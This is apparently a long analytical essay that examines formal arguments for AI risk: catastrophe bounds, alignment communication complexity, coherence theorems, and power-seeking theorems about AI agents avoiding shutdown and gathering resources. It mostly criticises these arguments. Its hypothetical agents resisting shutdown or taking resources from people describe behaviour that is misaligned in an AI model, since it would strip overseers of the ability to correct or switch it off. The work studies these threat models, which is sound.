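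The problem is obvious from Yao's calculation that a network with two inputs is safe only if its complexity, measured in neurons or parameters, is below 0.000028. A single neuron is about 35,000 times this limit. By the formula behind the limit, one neuron should make almost the whole input space catastrophic at a margin of 0.001. But one ReLU neuron has kinks only along one straight line, and in a circle of radius 1, at most about 0.13 per cent of the area is within 0.001 of that line. The formula also implies that catastrophes become more common as the margin shrinks, which contradicts another formula in the same preprint that makes them rarer.

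Even if typical functions were as bad as Yao believed, the conclusion wouldn't follow. A family of networks that can approximate every function can approximate good ones as well as bad ones, so we would still need to know which function training produces. Alfonseca and colleagues similarly inferred what a machine will run from what it can run.

Yao was right that real networks have a weakness of this general kind. Researchers can often make a network misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for people to notice. These adversarial examples are good evidence that many existing networks are fragile, but they can't prove that every possible network must be. Near the end, Yao conceded that a random input is unlikely to trigger a catastrophe, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that almost every input is a potential failure point.

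The preprint seems to have had almost no influence. Copies are easy to find, but citations and discussions are not. The halting-problem argument, by contrast, reached the press and needed a public reply.

### How long would it take to agree?

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, set out a more careful result about how many messages people and AI systems would have to exchange to reach agreement. The model has N agents and M tasks. Each task has up to D possible situations, and a function gives each situation a score between 0 and 1. The agents agree on a task if, with probability greater than 1 − δ, their estimates of the score are within ε of each other. They are rational and willing to cooperate but may start with different beliefs.

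For two agents and one task, Nayebi proved that the number of messages need not grow faster than D + 1/(ε²δ²). If ε and δ are both 0.1, the second term is 10,000. The first term, D, is the number of possible situations and can be far larger. It is about a million if each situation consists of 20 yes-or-no facts, and about a trillion if each consists of 40.

This is an upper bound, so it limits how long Nayebi's method takes, but a better method might be much faster. To show that alignment is hard, we need a lower bound that holds for every method. Under Nayebi's lower bound, any method needs a number of bits at least proportional to MN² log(1/ε) for some tasks, but other tasks may be easier. D doesn't appear in this bound. Nayebi acknowledged that better methods might get through large tasks faster, but the abstract still describes alignment as "intrinsically constrained" by the size of the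 task space, which the lower bound doesn't show.

The N² also looks too strong. In the proof, each agent has a private number, and all of them must estimate a quantity that depends on the total. Nayebi adds up the bits that each pair of agents needs, but one message can help many pairs. If 99 of 100 agents send their numbers to the remaining one, which adds up all 100 and sends back the total, they need 198 messages, although there are 4,950 pairs. This objection doesn't affect the dependence on the number of tasks, so Nayebi's advice to be selective about what we try to align still has some support.

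The part about agents with limited computing power contains another slip. Nayebi calculates a number with about 26 billion digits and says that agreement would take "at least around" that many steps. The number comes from an upper bound, so the phrase should be "at most".

These mistakes are easier to find and repair than Yao's, because Nayebi defined the terms and stated the assumptions. Nayebi also listed conditions that would make agreement easier, including fewer and smaller tasks and more similar starting beliefs. In response to objections such as the evidence that people don't reason as the model's agents do, Nayebi replied that the model is a best case, so anything that takes too long in it should be avoided in practice. That is reasonable where a lower bound shows that every method is slow, but where there is only an upper bound, a faster method may exist.

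## Do coherence theorems show that advanced AI will maximise expected utility?

Many formal arguments about AI risk start by assuming that an advanced AI system will maximise expected utility. Tarsney makes this assumption too, but calls it "undeniably a substantive assumption". People often defend it with coherence theorems, which they take to show that any agent who doesn't maximise expected utility will accept losses it could have avoided. A capable AI system wouldn't accept such losses, they say, so it must maximise expected utility. This argument uses real theorems, but they don't prove its conclusion.

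### The four axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best known of these theorems in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out its four axioms in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023):

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
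- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when it gets the same thing otherwise.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Suppose an agent likes coffee best, then tea, then water. We can give coffee a utility of 1 and water 0. If the agent is indifferent between tea and a 60 per cent chance of coffee (otherwise water), tea gets 0.6. The agent must then prefer tea to an even chance of coffee or water, which has an expected utility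 of 0.5. We could double all the numbers, or add seven to each, and they would describe the same preferences.

### From money pumps to machines

The losses come from a different kind of argument, the money pump, and appear nowhere in that theorem. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny for any swap it likes. Starting with A, it pays a penny to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has A again but is three pence poorer, and it would accept the same trades again.

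Eliezer Yudkowsky tells a similar story about pizza toppings in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. A plan is dominated if another available plan is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. Going round in circles is dominated by keeping A.

Omohundro used this idea to predict how AI systems would develop. In the AGI-08 talk, he imagined a machine that plays both chess and checkers and needs a way to weigh one against the other, which a utility function provides. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he added that a system will treat any irrationality in itself as a chance to improve. Yudkowsky described the pizza example as one of "a large family of coherence theorems" that all point towards expected utility. The full argument has five steps.

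| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if we can represent the agent as maximising expected utility. | Theorem |
| 2. An agent that violates an axiom is liable to choose dominated plans. | Theorem for circular preferences, under some assumptions; disputed for the rest |
| 3. Advanced AI systems won't choose dominated plans. | Prediction |
| 4. Advanced AI systems will therefore act as expected utility maximisers. | Follows from steps 1 to 3 |
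| 5. They will therefore pursue their goals relentlessly, gathering resources and resisting shutdown. | Needs further premises |

The AI researcher Rohin Shah proved a version of step 2 in the comments on Thornley's post. In Shah's model, an agent would pay a fixed sum for each possible swap. If no sequence of swaps can leave the agent back where it started but with less money, its preferences can't be circular.

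Thornley agreed that this was a theorem, but pointed out that transitivity requires more than having no circles of strict preference. Suppose someone can't taste one grain of sugar, so they are indifferent between any two cups of coffee that differ by a grain, but they prefer no sugar to a spoonful. Their preferences violate transitivity but contain no such circle. A trader could take their money only if they agreed to many swaps they were indifferent to.

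### What the cited theorems say

Thornley checked the theorems that people had cited for step 2 and found it in none of them. Some, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, are only about which preferences we can represent with a utility function. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they are about what someone believes, not what they should want. For example, someone who thinks that rain is 60 per cent likely and that no rain is also 60 per cent likely will pay 60p each for a bet that pays £1 if it rains and one that pays £1 if it doesn't, and so is sure to lose 20p.

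The complete class theorem comes closest to showing this. Under this theorem, a plan for responding to observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

One of Yudkowsky's examples has the same limitation. Robert, a hospital administrator, wants to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. If he pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one life, and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could switch and save two more lives with $900,000 to spare. To avoid such waste, he has to spend as if each life had a consistent price. The result is sound, but Robert started with a single quantity to maximise, so his preferences were already complete.

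Shah thought that Thornley's title was unfair, because nobody lists every assumption when putting a theorem into English. That is a reasonable defence of most summaries, but here the omitted assumption, completeness, is part of what step 4 has to establish. Leaving it out hides that the argument assumes some of its own conclusion. Pfleiderer made a similar complaint about claims of the form "Q shows that X".

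### Preferences with gaps

An agent can have incomplete preferences without being foolish. Thornley gives the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might have no preference between them, and still have none if we add a dollar to the egg. They aren't indifferent, because if they valued the two equally, the extra dollar would settle the choice. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, say that incomplete preferences are everywhere in ordinary life, and argue for revising decision theory to cover them.

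The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such people. Suppose you have the egg and a dollar. A trader offers you the album for both, and since you have no preference, you may accept. The trader then offers you only the egg for the album. Again you have no preference, so you may accept, which leaves you with the egg you started with and a dollar less.

But your preferences don't require you to accept both offers. Thornley proposes the rule that you never choose anything worse than an option you have already turned down. You turned down the egg and a dollar, so the rule stops you from now choosing the egg alone, and you keep the album. If you had owned the album all along, the rule would let you swap it for the egg.

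Thornley proved that the rule will never make you pass up an option for one you like less, if your strict preferences are transitive and you can foresee the offers and your own choices. Suppose the rule bans the album because it is worse than something you turned down earlier, and leaves you with a vase that you like even less. By transitivity, the vase is also worse than the thing you turned down. You would have foreseen ending up with only worse options, so you would not have turned that thing down. An agent that can't foresee its offers may still have to choose something it likes less, but Thornley blames this on its ignorance and not its preferences.

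An agent can therefore have incomplete preferences and still avoid dominated plans, so step 2 fails. Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book also offers money-pump arguments for the other axioms, but these assume completeness and can't be used against an agent with incomplete preferences.

However, avoiding waste may gradually fill the gaps in an agent's preferences. Another of Yudkowsky's characters, Alice, starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She swaps the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples. She could have avoided this by treating an orange as worth some consistent number of apples, even if she had no number in mind when she started. Similarly, an agent that follows Thornley's rule has to respect more and more of its past choices, and over time it may come to look like an agent with complete preferences.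 But valuing an orange at either 2 or 4 apples would have prevented Alice's loss. We can work out a utility function that describes her trades afterwards, but we couldn't have used it to predict them.

According to *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic*, John Wentworth argued that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated plans, and Sami Petersen replied that they need not. Thornley thinks the mistake has done practical harm, because researchers who believed the coherence argument didn't consider building AI systems with incomplete preferences. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* describes such a system. It has preferences among short futures and among long ones, but none between a short future and a long one. The hope is that it would then have no reason to resist being switched off.

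### Any behaviour maximises something

In 2018 Shah raised a different objection, aimed at step 5. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises it in two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising some utility function doesn't make an agent goal-directed.

A robot that does nothing but twitch shows why the first premise is true. We can assign a utility of 1 to the robot's complete history, including every twitch and the moment when somebody switches it off, and 0 to every other history. The robot has then maximised this function perfectly, without gathering resources or resisting shutdown. We can do the same for the victim of a money pump. If we give the highest utility to paying three pence and ending with A, the victim has also maximised utility by trading round the circle.

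This is compatible with Thornley's claim that some agents can't be represented as expected utility maximisers, because the two use different kinds of outcome. Thornley's outcomes are things like eggs and albums. Shah's are whole histories, so getting an album after turning down an egg is a different outcome from just getting an album. If outcomes are eggs and albums, step 4 is a definite claim, but an agent can violate the axioms without loss. If outcomes are whole histories, step 4 is true of every agent, so it implies nothing about resources or shutdown. Using histories to defend step 4 and ordinary outcomes to reach step 5 is the kind of slippage Romer described.

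Defenders of the argument can restrict what counts as an outcome. One contributor to *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic* points out that any system efficiently achieves goals we invent to fit it, but not every system uses money or energy efficiently. Learning that an AI system never wastes either would be informative. But we would need a reason to expect this, and the same contributor admits that a powerful system might produce vast resources and then use them badly.

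The comment on Shah's argument also makes the good point that if modelling something as an expected utility maximiser is useful, its behaviour will seem goal-directed. We can predict many of a chess program's moves by assuming that its goal is to win, whereas the twitching robot's utility function is just a record of its twitches. But we learn that a simple utility function fits the chess program by watching it play, and no theorem identifies such systems in advance.

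Grace (2021) argued in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence still pushes AI systems towards having goals, even if it doesn't guarantee them. Omohundro's self-improving machines show how this could happen, since a system that notices it is giving up resources only to return to where it started has a reason to change. This pressure affects only systems that already care about outcomes, though, so it doesn't affect the twitching robot, which isn't losing anything it wants. Shah also found some arguments for expecting AI systems to have goals plausible, but thought they didn't come from coherence theorems.

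### Utility as a description and as a motive

The word "utility" changes meaning between steps 4 and 5. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, it is a way of describing preferences. An agent whose utility for tea is 0.6 wants tea, not utility. Yudkowsky is careful about this, noting that Robert may never think of a price for a life, even if his spending fits one. In step 5, utility is something that drives the agent. Omohundro connected the two meanings by arguing that self-improving systems will come to represent their utility functions explicitly. That may be true of some systems, but it is a claim about their internal workings, which we can't infer from a pattern in their choices.

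The claim that an agent would pursue its goal "relentlessly" also needs support, since the chess machine that is rewarded for being in the "off" state switches itself off. Suppose an expected utility maximiser assigns a utility of 1 to making a cup of tea and 0 to failing, and is 99.9 per cent sure that it has made the tea. Checking again would raise this to 99.99 per cent, and nothing in its utility function counts against checking, so it checks again. Maximising expected utility could therefore turn a modest goal into endless effort. But a system whose choices only roughly fit a utility function might ignore such tiny gains.

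### Would a capable system avoid these losses?

Step 3 is a prediction about AI systems, and Bales and colleagues consider it unsettled whether such systems will have goals at all. In separate work, Adam Bales argued that a capable system might not bother to avoid every possible money pump. A pump does harm only if someone can and will offer the trades, and a swindler could instead use lies or threats, which also work on expected utility maximisers. Many company boards vote by majority, which can produce the cycles Condorcet described, yet competition hasn't eliminated such boards. Perfect consistency also takes computing power that a system could use for something else.

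Bales also noted that nobody has found a true money pump for continuity. An agent that will pay a penny to avoid any chance of disaster, however small, violates that axiom, but it gets some safety in return. He concluded that AI systems may come to resemble expected utility maximisers more closely, mainly in situations they often encounter.

Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He replies that a machine much more intelligent than us may look coherent because we couldn't spot its mistakes. But an agent that followed Thornley's rule would also make no visible mistakes of this kind, so we couldn't conclude from their absence that an agent's preferences were complete.

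A better argument for completeness comes from how developers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a reward puts every result on one scale. If one result earns 5 points and another earns 4, a system that picks between them at random averages 4.5, so training will tend to make it pick the first. This argument doesn't require anyone to exploit the system, and it counts against incomplete preferences as well as cyclic ones. But it doesn't show what a system will prefer when results earn the same reward, or in situations unlike those in training. Tarsney is also sceptical of the broader claim that optimisation will remove every departure from expected utility maximisation.

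Training may not aim at strict maximisation either. Another contributor to *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic* compares chatbots trained with human feedback to an agent that values both high scores and some randomness in its choices. Given two answers that score 1 and 0, that agent might pick the better one 73 per cent of the time, while a score maximiser would always pick it. Real systems will be approximately coherent at best, and the contributor who discussed money and energy knew of no theorem about approximate coherence.

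The demands of complex work are another reason to expect goals. A system that runs a hospital has to make thousands of trade-offs, and one with many gaps in its preferences might make them badly. Bales and colleagues report Joseph Carlsmith's argument that goals are very useful for complicated tasks, so developers may build them in deliberately or training may produce them. Eric Drexler disagrees and thinks developers can and should build advanced AI without goals of this kind. Even if Carlsmith is right, a system can have useful goals without having complete preferences. It could rank every way of spending a hospital's budget and still have no preference about how long it stays switched on.

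## What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

Even if an advanced AI system maximises expected utility, we can't infer from this alone whether it will gather resources or resist shutdown. Researchers have tried to address this question with power-seeking theorems, which prove that in certain simple worlds many different goals favour the same kinds of action.

### Taking resources from a region

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model a universe divided into regions. Each region has a state, which an agent can change by acting there. Some actions need resources, such as energy or machines, and some produce more of them. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region, adds these values up, and picks the plan with the highest total.

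Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens to one region, a forest. Suppose also that it can harvest the forest in a way that replaces whatever resources the harvest uses, and that the harvest would let it achieve more elsewhere than it could without the forest. Then every optimal plan takes something from the forest. This is because an agent whose plan takes nothing could switch to one that harvests the forest and uses the resources gained elsewhere. It would achieve more overall, so the first plan wasn't optimal.

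The result still holds if the agent cares a little about the forest. Suppose it can achieve a value of 100 elsewhere without harvesting the forest and 110 if it harvests. If the agent values the forest's best state only 3 more than its worst, harvesting gains it 10 and loses it at most 3, so it still harvests. If the difference is 15, the theorem doesn't apply, and the agent may or may not harvest.

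The theorem guarantees only one action that produces resources, which could be putting up a single solar panel. Benson-Tilsen and Soares relied on a toy example, the Bit Universe, to support the idea that an agent would strip a region bare. Each region is a row of 0s and 1s, and the agent wants 1s in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit to get energy, then use the energy to turn a 0 into a 1 elsewhere. If there is enough work to do elsewhere, it burns all the bits, or all but one, in any region it doesn't care about. Where it does care, it either turns 0s into 1s or burns them, so neither kind of region keeps its original pattern.

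Benson-Tilsen and Soares thought the real Earth would be worth stripping for resources, since each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and the living matter on it holds roughly ten times that much energy. This is an empirical argument about costs and benefits, which the theorems don't settle. They also noted that an agent in their model would trade with people as long as trade gained it more than force would.

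They claimed only that the mathematics confirmed Omohundro's intuitions "at least insofar as these simple models apply to reality". In their model, the agent is practically omniscient and is not part of the world it acts on, and regions affect one another only through the resources they supply. The model also assumes that resources exist and that having more of them never hurts. Turner (2019), in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, called the reliance on resources a big assumption and set out to do without it.

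### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues worked with Markov decision processes and described each policy by its visit distribution, which lists how many times the agent will visit each state, with later visits counting for less. The two-state chess machine, for example, makes 10 discounted visits to "on" if it stays on forever, and 1 to "on" and 9 to "off" if it switches off at the first chance. The value of a policy is the sum, over all states, of the discounted visits multiplied by the reward. The set of all visit distributions available from a state formally represents the agent's options there.

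They then defined the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, R(s) is its reward, and γ is the discount rate, which is 0.9 for the chess machine. V* is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns from s onwards. The average is over all the reward functions we think the agent might have, weighted by probability. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The fraction at the front converts the total into an amount per step, so that POWER doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

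A robot in a hallway must choose one of three rooms and stay there for good. If the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of the three rooms is worth 0.75 on average, so the hallway has a POWER of 0.75. A robot that is off has only one future, worth 0.5 on average, so "off" has a POWER of 0.5. A hallway with 99 rooms would have a POWER of 0.99.

These figures depend on the reward functions we average over. If they all rewarded only being off, "off" would have the most POWER. Tarsney later studied power in a more abstract framework and found that we can't always rank an agent's options by power, which may limit how much we can predict from it.

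POWER is also narrower than the everyday meaning of "power". It measures an agent's ability to earn reward, and the model does not separately represent other people whom the agent might have power over. Turner and colleagues said they "do not yet formally understand if, when, or why" agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

### What "most reward functions" means

Turner and colleagues count goals by taking a reward function and considering every way of reshuffling its rewards among the states. They say that "most reward functions favour X over Y" if, for every starting reward function, at least as many of the reshuffled versions favour X as favour Y.

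Suppose the robot can either let someone switch it off now or step into the hallway and later settle in room A, B or C. Its reward depends only on where it ends up. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four final outcomes. The robot chooses the outcome with a reward of 4, which is "off" in 6 of the assignments and one of the rooms in the other 18. Any four different numbers would give the same count.

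At least as many permutations favour staying on as favour shutdown, and we can prove this without listing them. If a permutation favours shutdown, swapping the rewards of "off" and room A puts the highest reward in room A, so the robot stays on. Different permutations remain different after the swap, so each one that favours shutdown is matched with its own permutation that favours staying on. The same argument works in worlds with far too many states to list.

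"Most" is weaker here than in ordinary English, because it includes an exact tie. If all four rewards are equal, no permutation favours either choice, and the definition still holds. Turner and colleagues did prove that the reverse claim fails if the larger set includes an extra option that is uniquely best for some reward function. In that case, for at least some sets of rewards, strictly more permutations favour staying on.

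The definition also gives every permutation the same weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that some may be more likely than others in practice, since "AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function". They added that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad behaviour.

### Two theorems about keeping options open

One of their main theorems, which holds at every discount rate, compares two actions, such as going left and going right. It assumes that the options on the right contain a copy of the options on the left, meaning that we can turn every visit distribution on the left into one on the right by swapping the names of pairs of states. It also assumes that the agent has no other way of reaching the states on either side. Going right is then optimal for most reward functions. If the agent can't come back after going left, going right also tends to lead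 to more POWER.

In their example, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. Each room has two places beyond its entrance. The agent can stay in either place on the right, but in only one on the left. The right therefore has a copy of every option on the left, and more, so most reward functions favour the right.

The theorem also applies to harmless behaviour. Turner and colleagues note that it suggests an agent won't immediately break a vase, because breaking it would leave the agent fewer options.

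*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) restates the theorem in simpler notation and applies it to shutdown in the same example, again at every discount rate. But the condition fails there, because nothing the agent can do in either room is a copy of shutting down. An agent that shuts down goes straight to one state and stays there, while an agent that enters a room has to spend a step in the entrance before it can settle anywhere.

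Turner and colleagues used a different theorem for shutdown. It concerns agents that maximise their average reward per step over an endless future, which corresponds to a discount rate of 1. This average depends only on the lasting outcome, which is either a single state where the agent stays or a cycle of states that it repeats forever. Suppose one set of lasting outcomes contains a copy of another set, and neither shares any states with the remaining outcomes that could be uniquely best. Most reward functions then lead the agent to the larger set.

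It follows that if an agent could stay for ever in any of several states, it tends not to end up in any particular one. The robot tends not to end up in room A, for example, because it ends up somewhere else under 18 of the 24 permutations. The same is true of "off". If the robot could leave room A, it might still pass through on the way to another outcome, but it can't leave "off", so it tends to avoid that state altogether.

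Turner gives an example from noughts and crosses. In one position, five of the available moves end the game and a sixth leaves five other endings open. If each of the ten endings is equally likely to have the highest reward, the sixth move is best for half of all goals and each of the others is best for a tenth. Which endings are wins doesn't matter, because the rewards don't depend on winning.

But an optimal policy doesn't always seek POWER. Turner and colleagues describe a junction where one route leads to a state with three possible outcomes and the other to a state with only two of those three. With random rewards, the first state has a POWER of 3/4 and the second 2/3. Two-thirds of the time, though, both routes can reach the best outcome, and going through the more powerful state is a detour.

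### How much the future has to matter

The count of 18 to 6 depends on the robot being patient. Suppose a robot that stays on reaches the hallway after one step and earns nothing there, while one that shuts down starts collecting the reward for "off" immediately. Staying on is then better only if γ times the best room's reward exceeds the reward for "off".

| Discount rate (γ) | Permutations that favour shutdown | Permutations that favour staying on |
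|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 18 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 18 | 6 |

At a discount rate of 0.4, the robot discounts later rewards so heavily that it usually prefers a decent reward now to a better one a step later. If it could also wait in the hallway forever, the theorem that covers every discount rate would apply. Shutdown could then never be the best choice more often than staying on, provided we reshuffled the hallway's reward too.

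The robot example suggests that the long-run result should still hold for agents that discount the future only slightly. Turner and colleagues showed that comparisons of POWER carry over to discount rates close enough to 1, but they left to future work whether the result about optimal actions does too.

### From avoiding shutdown to gathering resources

Turner and colleagues concluded that agents maximising average reward would generally stop us from deactivating them, if they physically could. In the next sentence they went further and conjectured that, when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Their proofs do not cover this conjecture, which, as Thorstad observes, they offered "without extended argument".

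The AI safety researcher John Wentworth explained in a review of Turner's post why the step is hard to prove in this kind of model, and Turner agreed. Each state of a Markov decision process describes the whole world at once, so the model has no separate parts that an agent could own, compete for or leave alone, which makes it hard even to define a resource.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares do include resources in their model, but only by assumption, and they could represent an agent's death only in what they called an ad hoc way. So their model covers resources and the other covers shutdown, but neither contains a proof that an agent would take resources from people to keep itself running.

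Turner and colleagues added that in many real tasks the agent can observe only part of the state, and that the policies AI systems learn are rarely optimal. They wrote that their results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power".

### Agents that don't choose the best option

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the counting doesn't require optimal policies. The proof about the robot needed only a swap of rewards that changed its choice from "off" to a room. They call a way of making decisions retargetable if permuting the rewards, or some other input, can redirect its choices. If there are n ways to redirect it from one set of outcomes to another, and they always produce different inputs, at least n times as many permutations favour the second set as the first. The reward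 for "off" can be swapped with the reward for any of three rooms, so the ratio is at least 3 to 1, which agrees with the count of 18 to 6, whereas the earlier paper guaranteed only that shutdown wouldn't be favoured by more permutations than the rooms.

Their main example is the video game Pac-Man. The player can die at once by touching a ghost, or survive and finish with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign values of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes.

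| How the player chooses | Favour survival | Favour death | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest value | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| The lowest value | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| At random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| At random among all outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A player who wants the worst possible result survives as often as one who wants the best, because survival covers two outcomes and death only one. In the third row, survival is strictly favoured in only a third of the permutations, although a caption in the paper puts it at two-thirds. The theorem still holds, because ties don't count against it.

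Choosing an outcome at random is different from pressing buttons at random, which would soon get Pac-Man killed. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. The theorem also doesn't cover programs that aren't retargetable, such as one that always walks into the ghost whatever the rewards are.

The result depends on what we permute. In another game, Montezuma's Revenge, suppose the player can start by going up, down, left or right, or by jumping, and only going down avoids death. If the player picks the action with the highest reward and we permute the rewards of the five actions, four times as many permutations favour another action as favour going down. If we permute the rewards of the final outcomes instead, most permutations favour going down, because the player has to survive to reach nearly all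 of those outcomes. Both results are correct, but to apply either one to a real system, we need to know whether its training lets us redirect its immediate actions or the outcomes it brings about. Turner and Tadepalli considered systems of the first kind less worrying but also less useful.

Turner and Tadepalli expected better training methods to produce more retargetable systems. An early method called DQN never learned to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so placing a reward elsewhere could not make it leave. Later methods explore much more of the game, and changing the reward can probably send them to many more places. Turner and Tadepalli described the extension to advanced AI as speculation, and wrote that their results "do not prove that we will build unaligned AI agents". In 2023 Turner added a note to the 2019 post, saying that its narrow technical claims were correct but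 that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it misrepresents the role of reward in training.

### Goals that fit the training

Developers train an AI system rather than picking its goals by shuffling rewards, and training rules out many goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore counted only the "training-compatible" goals, meaning those for which the system's behaviour in training was optimal.

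In CoinRun, a game used in AI research, a system learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. This behaviour fit two goals equally well, getting the coin and reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the system ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar imagine a trained system in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. They assume that it has learned a goal, drawn at random from the goals compatible with its training. They argue that training doesn't constrain the rewards of states the system has never visited, so we can permute those rewards and the goal will still be compatible. The proof then swaps the reward of shutdown with that of a state the system can keep returning to. If there are n such states and the discount factor γ is high enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the system to avoid shutdown, which is 75 per cent for three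 states and 99 per cent for 99.

Rewards can't be drawn uniformly at random from a set with no upper limit, but the proof only requires that permutations of the same rewards be equally likely.

The system in this model receives the reward for shutdown only once, whereas the optimal agents in the earlier model went on receiving it forever. Suppose the robot from the hallway has a discount rate of 0.9 and "off" has the highest reward, 4. Shutting down now brings a single reward of 4, while settling in the room worth 3 brings a total of 27, counted from the same moment. The robot therefore stays on in all 24 permutations, not just 18.

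Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. If the robot gets a negative reward at every step it stays on, shutting down can be the best choice both before and after the swap, and the proof fails.

They also assume that the system can't get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training. The proof seems to need the reverse as well, that the system couldn't have reached the new situation from those states, but they don't state this. Suppose that during training the system could have walked through a certain door but never did. A goal that places a huge reward behind the door doesn't fit that behaviour, so we can't freely move rewards there. Both conditions hold when the new situation is a game level cut off from the old ones, but both may fail when a system comes across an off switch during its ordinary work.

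## Do the power-seeking theorems support predictions about real AI systems?

Some writers already use the power-seeking theorems to make predictions about AI. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governance, cites the theorem of Turner and colleagues under a heading that includes the words "Why Capable Systems Develop Self-Preservation Goals". The text below it first says that capable systems "might develop" goals of this kind, but the next sentence drops the "might" and states that such goals, including self-protection, appear in advanced systems whatever their final objectives. What Turner and colleagues proved is that, in certain models, most permutations of a reward function favour keeping options open. To get from there to the prediction that AI will disempower humanity, we need several more premises:

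1. Real AI systems face situations that meet the theorem's conditions.
2. A trained system has goals, and pursues them much as the agent in the model pursues reward.
3. Training is about as likely to produce one permutation of those goals as another.
4. Keeping options open means taking resources or control away from people.
5. The system wants this more than anything it would have to sacrifice, even if humanity permanently loses power as a result.
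6. The system succeeds.

The proofs establish none of these assumptions, though some could be weaker and still support the predictions. For example, training need not treat all permutations alike, as long as it often produces harmful ones.

### Useful means and pursued means

Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence moves in one sentence from what would help an agent to what the agent will probably do. Thorstad treats these as separate claims. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He adds that the argument for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He calls this claim catastrophic goal pursuit.

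Gallow makes a similar point about the drawbacks of seeking power in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire would help with most people's goals, but few people try to become one, because it would take too much time and they would probably fail. An AI system that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to upgrade its own mind first. Some people reply that such drawbacks would be small for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about its desires. That seems only partly right, since a more capable agent is less likely to fail, whatever it wants.

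Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that even the claim about usefulness needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. One possible account is that promoting a goal means raising its probability, but there are others.

### Which situations do the theorems cover?

Ofer, a forum commenter, spent a long time on the work of Turner and colleagues and concluded that very few readers understood which situations their main theorems cover. Ofer counted about 19 definitions that a reader has to understand first, and complained that the paper gave no simple description of the environments its main claim covers. According to Ofer, the theorems may not apply where an agent can move in a cycle or undo an action, and they generally don't apply where chance affects what happens next.

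One of Ofer's examples resembles a car on a one-way street with five places. The car can stay at each place or drive on, and the last place counts as shutdown. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the car is patient, the first place has a POWER of about 0.83 and the second 0.80, because each move closes off one place. But the car stays at the first place only if that place has the highest reward, so driving on and losing POWER is optimal for four-fifths of the permutations of the rewards.

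Turner replied that the theorem about lasting outcomes still holds, since the car ends up shut down in only a fifth of permutations. Both were right, because avoiding shutdown is different from seeking POWER. The theorem linking the two requires that the lasting outcomes of one action don't overlap with those of the other, but on this street they do. Turner agreed that the paper should have explained this condition better.

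Randomness is a more serious limit. Suppose Pac-Man can either touch a ghost, which ends the game in one particular state, or survive while another ghost moves at random. The ghosts' positions are part of the state, so no plan that starts with surviving is certain to reach a particular ending. The proof requires surviving to offer an exact copy of what dying offers, and here it doesn't. Surviving still leaves more outcomes possible, and an agent would probably still tend to choose it, but the theorem doesn't prove this. Almost every real situation involves some randomness of this kind.

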